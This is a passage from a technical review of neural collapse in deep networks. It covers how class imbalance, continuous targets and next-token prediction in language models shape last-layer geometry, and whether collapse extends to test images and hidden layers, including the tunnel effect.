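The change is never negative. If $\zeta$ starts above zero, it grows faster and faster, but if it starts below zero, it only rises slowly towards zero. The same rule applies to cluster 2. About a quarter of the units start with a positive value for cluster 1 and a negative one for cluster 2, and they come to respond strongly to cluster 1 and weakly to cluster 2. About another quarter do the opposite. The sum of the units can then be positive for both clusters, as the label requires, although different units produce it for each cluster. The noise in a single input affects the weights much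 less than a cluster's mean does, because each mean occurs in a quarter of the inputs.

The theorem therefore shows one way the structure of the inputs can enter the features without help from the labels. It does not explain why that structure survives to the end of training, because it covers only a limited number of steps and its loss approximates the usual logistic loss only while the outputs are small. It also leaves out weight decay and requires far fewer training inputs than the cube root of the input dimension. That cube root is about 14.5 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 pixel values.

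Yang and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions in simulations with two-layer networks. They drew 500 points from each of eight Gaussian clusters, grouped the clusters in pairs, and gave both clusters in each pair the same label. They then divided the average squared distance between paired clusters by the average squared distance within a cluster. This ratio rose with the number of input dimensions and the number of hidden units, but weight decay had no visible effect. As with CIFAR-100, the network separated clusters that shared a label only if they were different enough to begin with.

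### Networks without sub-clusters

The effect depends on the architecture. DenseNet-121 gave results similar to ResNet-18 on Coarse CIFAR-10, but VGG did not separate the hidden classes at any stage. Its features for dogs and aeroplanes drew together as early as its features for different dogs, and the distances between dogs and aeroplanes stayed nearly equal to those between dogs, as they would if only the labels mattered. Yang and colleagues could not explain this exception. The shortcuts between layers, which VGG lacks, might help carry information about the image to the last layer, but they did not test this.

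How much of the hidden class structure survives depends on the training settings as well as on the data and labels. Yang and colleagues tried all nine combinations of three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, and the hidden classes were more distinct with some combinations than with others. Six of the runs reached exactly zero training error and two came within 0.5% of it, but the run with the highest learning rate and weight decay failed to fit the training set well.

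### Similarities between classes

In Coarse CIFAR-10, the effect of the images shows up inside the label clusters. Yang and colleagues also constructed Fine CIFAR-10, which tests whether the images affect the distances between clusters too. It randomly splits each original class into two, giving 20 labels. Half of the dogs might be labeled "dog A" and half "dog B", with no visible difference between the two halves.

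In a perfect simplex of 20 classes, the two groups of dogs would be as far from each other as from the ships. Early in training, the features formed ten clusters, one for each original class. The two halves of each class moved apart later, when the network memorised the random split, but at the end of training they were still closer to each other than to other classes. The images therefore also affected the spacing between labels, contrary to NC2.

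Networks trained on ordinary labels also pass through a stage in which similar classes are close together. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) studied networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each class has a place in WordNet, a database of word meanings in which "bulldog" and "spitz" both come under "dog". The study counted an answer as correct at the broader level if it was in the right category, so mistaking a bulldog for a spitz still counted as recognising a dog.

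Accuracy on broad categories came close to its maximum within the first epochs, long before accuracy on single classes did. Broad categories are easier to guess, so Malashin and colleagues also sorted the classes into random categories of the same sizes. After they corrected for guessing, only the meaningful categories had the early advantage, and accuracy on random categories rose no faster than accuracy on single classes. One-hot labels contain no information about the meaningful categories, so the network must have learned them from the photographs.

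Malashin and colleagues also compared the distances between classes in feature space with their distances in WordNet. The two agreed early in training, but the terminal phase removed the relations between classes from the last layer. Some signs of collapse appeared earlier for broad categories than for individual classes.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, followed the same process in transformers trained on small artificial languages, where they knew all the similarities in advance. In the simplest language, each input has an identification number, a colour word such as "dark red" and a shape word such as "small circle". The label combines the basic colour and shape, here "red circle". There are 800 inputs and eight labels. Under a one-hot loss, "red circle" is as different from "red square" as from "blue star", but inputs for the two red labels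 use the same set of colour words.

At intervals during training, the researchers computed the dot products between the features of all pairs of inputs. They correlated this table with two ideal tables. The first scores each pair by the number of attributes the inputs share (0, 1 or 2), and the second gives 1 to pairs with the same label and 0 to all others. The correlation with shared attributes rose early and then declined, while the correlation with the labels increased later. In the largest model, the similarities between attributes were clear after 30 epochs and had weakened by epoch 10,000. Larger models moved further towards the simplex, and the overall pattern was the same in the other two languages.

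Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis interpret the structure that Yang and colleagues found as a temporary phase of this kind. That is plausible for Fine CIFAR-10, where the two halves of each class were still moving apart during training, but less certain for Coarse CIFAR-10, where the sub-clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs. The two experiments are hard to compare, because one ran for 10,000 epochs on 800 short inputs and the other for 1,000 epochs on 50,000 photographs. Neither can show what unlimited training would do to an image classifier.

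### What remains inside a cluster

In these experiments, the labels determined how many main clusters formed and which photographs belonged to each. Given enough capacity and time, they also led to roughly equal spacing between the clusters. This held even when the classes were random or combined dogs with aeroplanes. The variation within each cluster could still follow the images. The labels may therefore explain why two networks agree on the arrangement of the clusters, but five labels cannot explain why both would separate dogs from aeroplanes within a cluster.

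This remaining variation can be large. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that, in Papyan and colleagues' experiments, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 for MNIST but more than 1 for ImageNet, a harder dataset.

The usual NC1 measure can also miss some of it, because it covers only the directions in which the class means differ. The means of five merged classes span four dimensions, so in a ResNet-18 with 512 feature dimensions, dogs and aeroplanes could differ in the other 508 without affecting NC1. If the classifier weights are aligned with the class means, only weight decay reduces such differences, and it may take a long time to remove them if it is weak.

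*BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports this kind of variation in a much larger model, trained on images of living things in about 952,000 classes. Differences between images of the same species survived extensive training, in directions perpendicular to the differences between species, so the researchers concluded that neural collapse had not occurred. Unlike the CIFAR-10 networks, the model also had unbalanced classes and far more classes than feature dimensions. A simplex is impossible with that many classes.

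## What geometry appears when the targets are unequal, continuous or words?

Balanced one-hot labels make every pair of classes equivalent, and the simplex has the same symmetry. Most training targets are less symmetric. Some classes have far more examples than others, some targets are measurements such as a length or an angle, and language models are trained to predict the next word, which can differ each time the same preceding text occurs.

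The unconstrained features model makes predictions for these cases too, and one calculation covers most of them. Write the scores of all the training examples as a table $Z=WH$, with a row for each class and a column for each example. Many pairs of weights and features have the same product $Z$. If the penalty on both is equally strong, the cheapest pair splits each singular value of $Z$ evenly between them, so that

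$$WW^\top = (ZZ^\top)^{1/2}, \qquad H^\top H = (Z^\top Z)^{1/2}.$$

The table $WW^\top$ contains the dot products between weight vectors, and $H^\top H$ contains the dot products between the features of different examples. For balanced one-hot labels and weak weight decay, $Z$ is a multiple of the centred labels, and both tables describe a simplex. Other targets give a different $Z$ and therefore different angles.

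### Frequent and rare classes

Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, give an example with two frequent classes (say, cat and dog) of 50 training images each and two rare ones (ship and lorry) of 5 each. They look for the smallest weights and features for which the correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least 1, which describes the limit of very weak weight decay. They prove that the optimal scores do not depend on the class sizes. With $C$ classes, the correct class always scores $1-1/C$ and the others $-1/C$, here 0.75 and −0.25.

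The class sizes affect how weights and features share the work of producing these scores. The penalty counts each weight vector once, but it counts a class's features once per image. Long features are therefore ten times as expensive for dogs as for ships. At the optimum, the frequent classes have long weight vectors and short features, and the angles change as well. In this example, the formulas above give the following angles:

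| Pair of classes | Angle between weight vectors | Angle between features |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog (both frequent) | 117° | 101° |
| Cat and ship (one of each) | 112° | 105° |
| Ship and lorry (both rare) | 85° | 130° |
| Any pair, if all classes were equally large | 109.5° | 109.5° |

All images of a class still share one point, but the equal angles (NC2) and the alignment of weights with class means (NC3) no longer hold. The weight vectors for ships and lorries are close together only because both classes are rare. If cats and ships were the rare classes, their weight vectors would be 85° apart instead. Class sizes can reflect facts about the world, such as how common an animal is, but also how someone collected the photographs.

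Weight decay matters more here than with balanced classes, where it only sets the size of the frame. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that no fixed amount of weight decay produces exactly the shape in the table, although the optimum approaches it as weight decay goes to zero. They also trained ResNet-18s on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks approached the predicted shape much faster than they approached the simplex. The fit worsened as the imbalance grew, and was better for the weights than for the features.

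The weight vectors of rare classes move closer together as the imbalance grows. In the four-class example, the cosine between "ship" and "lorry" is 0.08 when the frequent classes are 10 times as large, 0.56 at 100 times and 0.84 at 1,000 times. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) analysed a model that limits the average squared length of weights and features instead of penalising it. Above a certain ratio of class sizes, all the rare classes in this model have the same weight vector at the optimum, which the paper called minority collapse. The rare classes then get the same score for every image, so the network cannot tell them apart.

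They derived the effect from the model before looking for it in real networks. They then trained a VGG13 on subsets of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images in each of seven classes and fewer in the other three. The average cosine between the three rare classes' weight vectors reached 1 at close to the predicted ratio, for both strengths of weight decay they tried.

A network that has merged two classes misclassifies some of its training images, so minority collapse cannot occur in a network with zero training error. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that in the unconstrained features model it does not occur at any finite ratio of class sizes if weight decay is weak enough. The model contains no images, so when it does merge rare classes, it merges dogs with ships just as it merges dogs with cats. Minority collapse is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network has discovered a broader category.

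### Continuous targets

Regression networks predict numbers instead of classes. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, studied networks that predict several numbers at once, as in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert's actions. They found three trends:

- The features collapse to a subspace with as many dimensions as there are targets. With a single target, this is a line.
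- The features also collapse to the subspace that the weight vectors span.
- The lengths and angles of the weight vectors approach values that depend on the covariance matrix of the targets, which records how much each target varies and how the targets vary together.

Without regularisation, they found no collapse.

The formula for $WW^\top$ explains the last trend. With squared error, a free bias and weak weight decay, the scores $Z$ approach the targets minus their average. The matrix $ZZ^\top$ is then a multiple of the targets' covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so $WW^\top$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{1/2}$.

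Suppose a network predicts people's height and arm span from photographs, with both measurements scaled to have variance 1. If their correlation is 0.8, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are 1.8 and 0.2, and the formula gives an angle of 60° between the two weight vectors. If the measurements were uncorrelated, the angle would be 90°. So the angle reflects a fact about the world, namely that tall people tend to have long arms. The features contain more information about the world, since they place people with similar measurements close together.

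But all of this information is in the targets. If we randomly shuffled the measurements among the photographs, keeping each person's two measurements together, the covariance would stay the same. A network with enough capacity to memorise the shuffled data should still end up with a 60° angle, just as networks trained on random class labels formed a simplex.

*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) extends the definition to deeper layers. In a classifier, the differences between class means are the signal, and the variation within classes is noise. In regression, the signal is the variation in the features that corresponds to the targets. Collapse, as the paper defines it, requires the upper layers to extract this signal and suppress other variation in both their features and their weights.

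### More classes than dimensions

Face recognition systems, retrieval systems and language models often have many more classes than feature dimensions, so a simplex with one vertex per class does not fit. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) propose that training instead maximises the smallest one-vs-rest margin, which measures how well a class is separated from all the others together. They prove this for the unconstrained features model with vectors of fixed length, under certain conditions on the number of classes and dimensions, and report that practical networks behave the same way.

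Gao and colleagues call the corresponding arrangement a Grassmannian frame. Unlike a simplex, it exists for any number of classes and dimensions. If the loss treats all the classes alike, the frame contains no more information about the world than a simplex does. But the inputs could influence which classes become neighbours, as with four classes in a plane.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model reads a stretch of text, the context, and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each token in the vocabulary is a class with its own weight vector, and each context has its own last-layer features. *Linguistic Collapse*, by Wu and Papyan (2024), was the first systematic study of neural collapse in this setting. It lists four conditions for collapse that language models do not meet:

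- The vocabulary is larger than the number of feature dimensions.
- Some tokens are much more frequent than others.
- The same context can have different continuations.
- Training usually ends after a few epochs, long before the terminal phase.

Wu and Papyan trained their models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote with a vocabulary of about 1,500 words. Their version contains 29,233 distinct tokens, each occurring about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Over half the texts begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows the phrase in only about three quarters of these, so no model can predict every token correctly.

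Their 30 architectures had 1 to 12 layers, 64 to 1,024 feature dimensions and 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. They trained the models for 1, 3 or 10 epochs with two strengths of weight decay and compared the measures of collapse with the validation loss (the loss on held-out text).

Larger models and longer training generally produced lower NC1 values, more evenly spread class means and closer agreement with the nearest-mean rule. All three were associated with lower validation loss. Stronger weight decay increased collapse. The class means did not align with the weight vectors at any scale. The means could not form an exact simplex because, even in 1,024 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that at least one pair of the 29,233 means has an absolute cosine of at least 0.031.

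Part of the improvement in NC1 may come from the class means growing longer. For each pair of tokens, Wu and Papyan divided the within-class variance by the squared distance between the class means, then divided by the squared distance again to give more weight to tokens that are hard to separate. Doubling all the features therefore divides the measure by four, although their arrangement has not changed. Wu and Papyan also report that the class means became longer in wider models and with more training.

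*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that the same extra division created a false trend spanning two orders of magnitude in an earlier version of the paper. The standard measure showed no consistent trend with size across 14 pretrained models.

Average cosines can mislead too. Abrahao proves that $K$ centred vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of exactly $-1/(K-1)$, however they are arranged. If four class vectors form two coinciding pairs that point in opposite directions, their average cosine is $-1/3$, the same as for a regular tetrahedron. Detecting equal angles requires measuring how much the individual cosines vary.

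Wu and Papyan also tested whether collapse correlates with better prediction when model size and training are fixed. They trained 21 copies of a two-layer model for one epoch, changing only the order of the training data. Agreement with the nearest-mean rule and even spread of the class means each accounted for about 49% of the variation in validation loss, and alignment between means and weights accounted for 32%. NC1 accounted for 19%, with a p-value of 0.0485, which would not be significant after correcting for the seven measures they tested. These correlations come from one small architecture and do not show that collapse improves prediction.

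### What the next words determine

The simplex may also be the wrong standard for language, because the targets are not one-hot when a context can have several continuations. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) derives the shape to expect instead. It uses the unconstrained features model, in which each distinct context can have any features. A context's target is the list of words that follow it in the training text, with their frequencies. The analysis assumes at least as many feature dimensions as words in the vocabulary and takes the limit as weight decay goes to zero.

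Because the next word is uncertain, the loss cannot fall below the average entropy of the next word. To reach this minimum, the model has to reproduce the next-word frequencies exactly. If "barked" follows "The dog" four times as often as "slept", the model's score for "barked" has to be higher by $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

A word that never follows "The dog" should have a probability of zero, which no finite score can produce. The gap between the scores of words that follow a context and those of words that never do therefore grows without limit, and it eventually determines the directions of the features and the weights. The gap depends on which words follow a context but not on how often they do.

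To find the directions, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues look for the table of scores $Z$ with the smallest nuclear norm that meets two conditions in every column. All words that follow the context must have equal scores, and these must exceed the scores of all other words by at least 1. In many cases the solution is the centred support matrix

$$\tilde S_{zj} = S_{zj} - \frac{|S_j|}{V},$$

or close to it. Here $S_{zj}$ is 1 if word $z$ ever follows context $j$ and 0 otherwise, $|S_j|$ is the number of different words that follow context $j$, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. When every context has exactly one next word and all the words are equally frequent, the result is the familiar simplex.

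Two contexts with the same set of next words end up with features in the same direction, even if the frequencies of those words differ between the contexts. This is called subspace collapse. The model can still predict different frequencies because it encodes them in the small part of the scores that stays finite.

### Dogs, cats, ships and lorries

Consider a small training text with four contexts and eight possible next words:

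- "The dog" precedes "slept", "ate" and "barked".
- "The cat" precedes "slept", "ate" and "purred".
- "The ship" precedes "arrived", "left" and "sank".
- "The lorry" precedes "arrived", "left" and "braked".

The dot product of columns $i$ and $j$ of $\tilde S$ is the number of next words that contexts $i$ and $j$ share, minus $|S_i||S_j|/V$. The subtracted term is 9/8 here, so the dot product is 1.875 for a context with itself, 0.875 for "The dog" and "The cat", and −1.125 for "The dog" and "The ship". A test from Zhao, Behnia and colleagues confirms that $\tilde S$ is an exact solution in this example. The matrix of the features' dot products, $H^\top H$, is therefore given by the formula as the square root of the matrix of these dot products.

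Now suppose each context had only its last word as a continuation, so that "barked" always followed "The dog" and "purred" always followed "The cat". The targets would then be one-hot. The table below compares the two cases, with cosines computed after subtracting the average of the four feature vectors.

| Pair of contexts | Shared next words | Cosine with three next words each | Cosine with one-hot targets |
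|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog", "The cat" | 2 | 0.06 | −0.33 |
| "The ship", "The lorry" | 2 | 0.06 | −0.33 |
| "The dog", "The ship" | 0 | −0.53 | −0.33 |

When each phrase has three possible next words, the angle between "The dog" and "The cat" shrinks from 109° to 87°, while the angle between "The dog" and "The ship" grows to 122°. The model has to give "slept" and "ate" high scores after both "The dog" and "The cat", and the most efficient way to do so is to give the two phrases similar features.

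The geometry now contains a fact about the world, that dogs and cats both sleep and eat. This fact came from the targets, since the predicted features would be the same if we replaced the four phrases with arbitrary codes but kept the next words. At the optimum of this model, the last layer contains as much of the world's structure as the targets supply. Balanced one-hot labels supply none of the similarities between classes, while the varied continuations of ordinary text supply many of them.

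Zhao, Behnia and colleagues compared these predictions with transformers trained almost to the minimum loss. One had four layers and learned about 400 distinct contexts from TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 104 words. The similarities between its features closely matched the predicted pattern. Contexts such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had similar features because similar words follow them. The weight vectors of verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" were also close to one another, as were those of adjectives such as "clever", "fat" and "furry". The predictions also matched a 12-layer transformer trained on 100 stories, for which they used $\tilde S$ as an approximation.

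These models meet the theory's assumptions much better than ordinary language models, which have more words than dimensions and do not reach the minimum loss. The theory's emphasis on which words follow a context, regardless of how often, also applies in the limit of minimum loss, where a misprint that occurs once counts as much as a continuation that occurs a thousand times.

### Grammar and meaning

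The same matrix also suggests an order in which a model learns distinctions. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) treats each singular direction of $\tilde S$ as a concept that divides both words and contexts into opposing groups. It shows that, in the unconstrained features model with squared error and small starting values, a direction with singular value $\sigma$ emerges after a time proportional to $1/\sigma$.

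In the example above, the direction that separates animals from vehicles has a singular value of $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. The directions that separate dogs from cats and ships from lorries each have a singular value of 1. The model would therefore learn the difference between animals and vehicles in less than half the time it needs for the finer distinctions.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed this order in a two-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy on sentences about organisms. The model separated animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned narrower groups, such as things that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. The order here comes from the targets, whereas the ImageNet networks that learned broad categories first got those categories from the photographs.

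On larger samples from TinyStories and Wikipedia, with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts, single directions had no clear meaning, but combinations of five to seven picked out recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. Most of these groups were grammatical, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute to the small samples and simple contexts.

The groups of words found in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, were more varied. That test used the singular directions of GPT-2's own weights, because the support matrix of its training text would have taken too much computation. The result shows that the weights contain meaningful groups, but not that the pattern of next words produced them.

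### Contexts that occur only once

Long contexts are a problem for the explanation by shared next words. A phrase such as "The dog" occurs many times in a large collection of text, with many continuations, but a passage of several hundred words usually occurs once, with one continuation. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis point out that most training examples for modern language models are therefore practically one-hot. If a model could assign any features to any context, contexts with the same next word would collapse together regardless of their meaning.

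The transformers they trained on artificial languages moved towards this state, but the training ran for as many as 10,000 epochs on a few hundred inputs. A large language model processes most of its text only a few times and cannot memorise a separate set of features for every passage. It has to treat similar passages alike, which may have a similar effect to pooling their next words. In that case, which contexts share information depends on the inputs, and the unconstrained features model leaves out this dependence.

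### Measurements on larger language models

Abrahao examined 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, as they processed text from Wikipedia. For each model, Abrahao grouped the tokens into ten categories by the similarity of their class means and split the total variance of the features near the output into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance, 13 models | Share of variance, GPT-2 XL |
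|---|---|---|
| Different contexts with the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

If these models had collapsed in the sense of NC1, the first row would be close to zero. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size and hardly changed when the analysis covered about 25,000 tokens instead of about 500. Abrahao therefore argues that the remaining variation stores information about the context, rather than being unfinished collapse that more scale or training would remove.

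Suppose the next word is a verb, and the context determines whether it is "barked" or "sank". If all contexts that precede a verb had the same features, the model could not use the context to choose between the two verbs. Abrahao proves, for categories of two tokens, that the spread of the features must be at least proportional to the information the context gives about which token comes next. For larger categories, this remains a conjecture.

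Across four models and four ways of forming the categories, tokens in the same category differed more where the context was more informative. The correlation was about 0.76 after Abrahao accounted for how frequent, numerous and unpredictable the tokens were. Total variance showed no such relationship. The test therefore supports the theory for the second row of the table, but it doesn't show how much of the first row, which is much larger, is useful information about the context.

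Saved versions of the Pythia models show how the third row changed during training. Differences between categories rose to 15–21% of the variance within the first thousand steps and fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. In four of the six model sizes, they then grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Abrahao repeated the analysis on OLMo-2, another family of language models, with four criteria fixed in advance, and three were met. The early rise and fall resembles that in the artificial languages, but the later recovery does not, so their steady decline towards the simplex poorly describes these language models over the training they received.

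## Does collapse extend to new images and earlier layers, and what does it cost?

Most measurements of collapse in image classifiers so far come from training images and from the last layer, where the labels have the most influence. If networks also mapped new photographs of dogs to a single point, or if this collapse happened many layers before the output, their later layers would contain little besides the label. Otherwise, the remaining variation is a better place to look for what networks learn from the photographs themselves.

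### Collapse on test images

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, define collapse separately for training images and new images. In each definition the training set has a fixed, finite size, and only the length of training goes to infinity:

- Train collapse: the features of every training image converge to the point of its class.
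- Weak test collapse: the features of every new image converge to one of the class points, possibly the wrong one.
- Strong test collapse: the features of every new image converge to the point of its most probable class.

Both kinds of test collapse have to occur for training sets of any size. This makes strong test collapse practically impossible, since a network trained on ten photographs would have to classify new ones as well as any classifier could. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, since one could add layers that replace a trained network's features with a one-hot code for its answer. An ordinary network has no such layers and is unlikely to send a continuous range of new photographs to exactly ten points.

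Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 until the training loss was close to zero. Like Rupa, they measured collapse as the variation within classes divided by the variation between them. This ratio often fell close to zero on training images, though not always on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. It stayed well above zero on test images for every combination of network and dataset.

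Misclassified photographs account for some of this spread. Suppose a network sent every test photograph exactly to a corner of a ten-class simplex, but chose the wrong corner for 10% of them, with the mistakes spread evenly over the other nine classes. The ratio would still be 0.27. To measure weak collapse, Hui and colleagues replaced the true classes with k-means clusters, which removes the effect of such mistakes. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this ratio was lower but still did not approach zero, so the test photographs also spread out within the clusters.

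As the number of CIFAR-10 training images rose from 12,500 to 50,000, the test images clustered more tightly and the training images less tightly. Hui and colleagues stopped these runs at a fixed, very small loss. They expect that the training images would collapse completely for every training-set size if training continued indefinitely.

### New classes

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse does carry over to new images, and even to classes that were absent from training. For two classes with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, they measure

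$$V = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_1+\operatorname{Var}_2}{2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_c$ is the average squared distance of the features of class $c$ from their mean. $V$ is zero when each class has shrunk to its own point.

They prove two bounds. The first is that, for new images of two training classes, $V$ is at most its value on the training images plus terms that typically shrink like $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of training images per class. The second bound treats the training classes as random draws from a larger collection. If a network has collapsed on many training classes, $V$ should also be small on average for new classes from the same collection, with an error that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt l$ for $l$ training classes. This requires the features to keep any two classes a minimum distance apart, which nobody can guarantee in advance.

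Tight clusters would explain why a network can learn new classes from a few examples. With $k$ new classes and $n$ examples of each, Galanti and colleagues show that the nearest-mean rule has an average error of at most $16(k-1)V(1+1/n)$. For five classes and five examples of each, this bound is $76.8\,V$, which is better than guessing only if $V$ is below about 0.01. They get a much stronger bound by assuming that the features are Gaussian.

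In their experiments, networks trained on between 5 and 60 classes. During training, $V$ fell on both the training and the test images of these classes. On new classes, $V$ was lower for networks that had trained on more classes, and those networks classified images of the new classes more accurately after learning from five examples of each. But $V$ remained relatively large on new classes, except on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters.

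The new classes also have to resemble the old ones. CIFAR-FS and FC-100 both split the classes of CIFAR-100 into training and test classes. CIFAR-FS splits them at random, whereas FC-100 keeps whole superclasses together, so its test classes have no close relatives in the training set. With five examples per class, the basic version of the method reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-FS and 57% on FC-100. Part of this gap may arise because FC-100 takes its test classes from only four superclasses, which makes them harder to tell apart.

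The two groups' measurements are compatible. Galanti and colleagues report that the spread of test images falls, and Hui and colleagues that it does not fall to zero. Hui and colleagues point out that their definition keeps the training set fixed, whereas the extra terms in Galanti and colleagues' bounds vanish only as the numbers of images and classes grow.

The two papers disagree about what the tighter clusters explain. Galanti and colleagues present collapse as the reason networks can learn new classes from few examples. Hui and colleagues are not surprised that tighter test clusters go with better accuracy, because widely spread features lead to noisy decisions, but they do not think this shows that collapse causes the better accuracy.

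The loss contains no term for a class that is absent from training, so if photographs of that class still cluster, the network must be applying features it learned from other classes. The clustering then depends on what the photographs have in common, and the labels affect it only indirectly.

### Collapse in the hidden layers

Neural collapse describes the last layer, but researchers can compute the same quantities for any hidden layer. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) computed them for a plain six-layer network, a VGG11 and a ResNet18. They trained each network on five image datasets with squared error, then passed all the training images through it and recorded the output of every layer they studied.

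Most layers showed some collapse, and deeper layers usually showed more. The variation within classes (NC1) fell steadily over the earlier layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means (NC2) kept approaching those of a simplex throughout the network. For example, photographs of dogs clustered together mostly in the earlier layers, but the position of that cluster relative to those of cats and ships kept changing up to the last layer.

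Parker and colleagues also compared the network's final answer with the class whose mean was nearest in each layer. On MNIST and SVHN, the two agreed on all training images well before the last layer, but on CIFAR-100 they agreed only in the final layers. So on an easy dataset, many later layers only refine the geometry. The study did not include test images, so it doesn't show whether the earlier layers could classify new images equally well.

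CIFAR-100 was an exception for NC1 too, because the variation within its classes did not clearly fall during training. But Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto trained plain networks of the same size and found that NC1 fell with depth, and at every layer with further training. They report no exception for CIFAR-100, so the earlier one may come from the training settings.

Hui and colleagues suggest that collapse may spread backwards from the output. In a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most. The layer before it collapsed later and less, and the first layer collapsed least. They describe this single experiment as preliminary.

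### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to measure how much a network still gains from its later layers. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the features of one layer while the rest of the network stays unchanged. Its accuracy shows how easily the classes can be read from that layer.

In their networks, probe accuracy rose over the first layers and then almost stopped rising. They call the first part of the network the extractor and the rest the tunnel. The tunnel begins at the layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, and the table gives this layer. CINIC-10 has as many classes as CIFAR-10 but several times as many images.

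| Network | Number of layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 13 | 4 | not listed | not listed |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 | 29 | 17 |

The exact boundary between the extractor and the tunnel depends on the threshold. Raising it from 95% to 98% moves the start of the tunnel to layer 29 in the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, but doesn't change the VGG-19 figures. Adding layers to a plain network lengthened the tunnel and left the extractor about the same length.

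The features lose dimensions inside the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions in which the variance was at least a thousandth of the variance in the widest direction. In the plain network and the VGG-19, this number fell to about the number of classes, as expected near collapse. In the VGG-19, it fell within the first 75 training steps, whereas neural collapse in the last layer develops mainly in the terminal phase of training. The features may therefore lose most of their dimensions long before each class's features shrink to a point.

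In the VGG-19, the clusters also kept contracting inside the tunnel while their centres moved apart. Parker and colleagues found that most of the contraction happened earlier, but they studied shallower networks and measured the spread relative to the distances between classes.

The tunnel damages features that other tasks could use. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then trained probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. The best layer for the new classes was usually the last one before the tunnel, and accuracy fell as the number of dimensions fell. The network had reduced variation that was irrelevant to its own ten classes, but the new classes depended on some of that variation.

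### Networks without a tunnel

Those experiments all used 32 × 32 pixel images and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect is universal. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and used probes to measure every layer's accuracy on eight other datasets. For each dataset, they divided the probe accuracy at the last layer before the classifier by the accuracy at the best layer. A value of 100% means that the later layers did not reduce probe accuracy.

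On average over the eight datasets, 39 networks retained less than 80% of their best accuracy, and 13 retained between 80% and 90%. Another eight retained between 90% and 95%, and four retained at least 95%. Several conditions made a large difference:

- Data augmentation raised the average from 64% to 78%.
- A VGG-style network with 11 layers retained 89%, and one with 17 layers 69%.
- With the number of training images fixed at 10,000, dividing them into 100 classes instead of 10 greatly reduced the tunnel. Adding more images per class had much less effect.

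Every network trained on CIFAR had a tunnel. Among eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, only the two ResNet-50s had one, and theirs were weak. Harun and colleagues conclude that more varied training data lengthens the extractor and, with enough variety, eliminates the tunnel. Much of the research on neural collapse uses CIFAR-10 without augmentation, so the networks studied probably discard more information than networks used in practice.

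Defining the tunnel by the network's own task can also place its start after the layer where accuracy on other datasets begins to fall. In a 17-layer network trained on small ImageNet-100 images, that decline began at layer 9, but the probe for the network's own classes did not reach 95% of its final accuracy until layer 14.

The two groups also disagree about whether the late layers depend on the task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Combining the early layers from the first stage with the late layers from the second hardly changed accuracy on the first five classes (92.0% before and 92.5% after). Harun and colleagues made the same swap in a ResNet-18 trained on two halves of ImageNet-100, and accuracy on the first half fell from 64% to 38%. Late layers may compress any five simple classes in much the same way, but they seem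 to learn more specific features for 50 harder ones.

### What a collapsed feature cannot do

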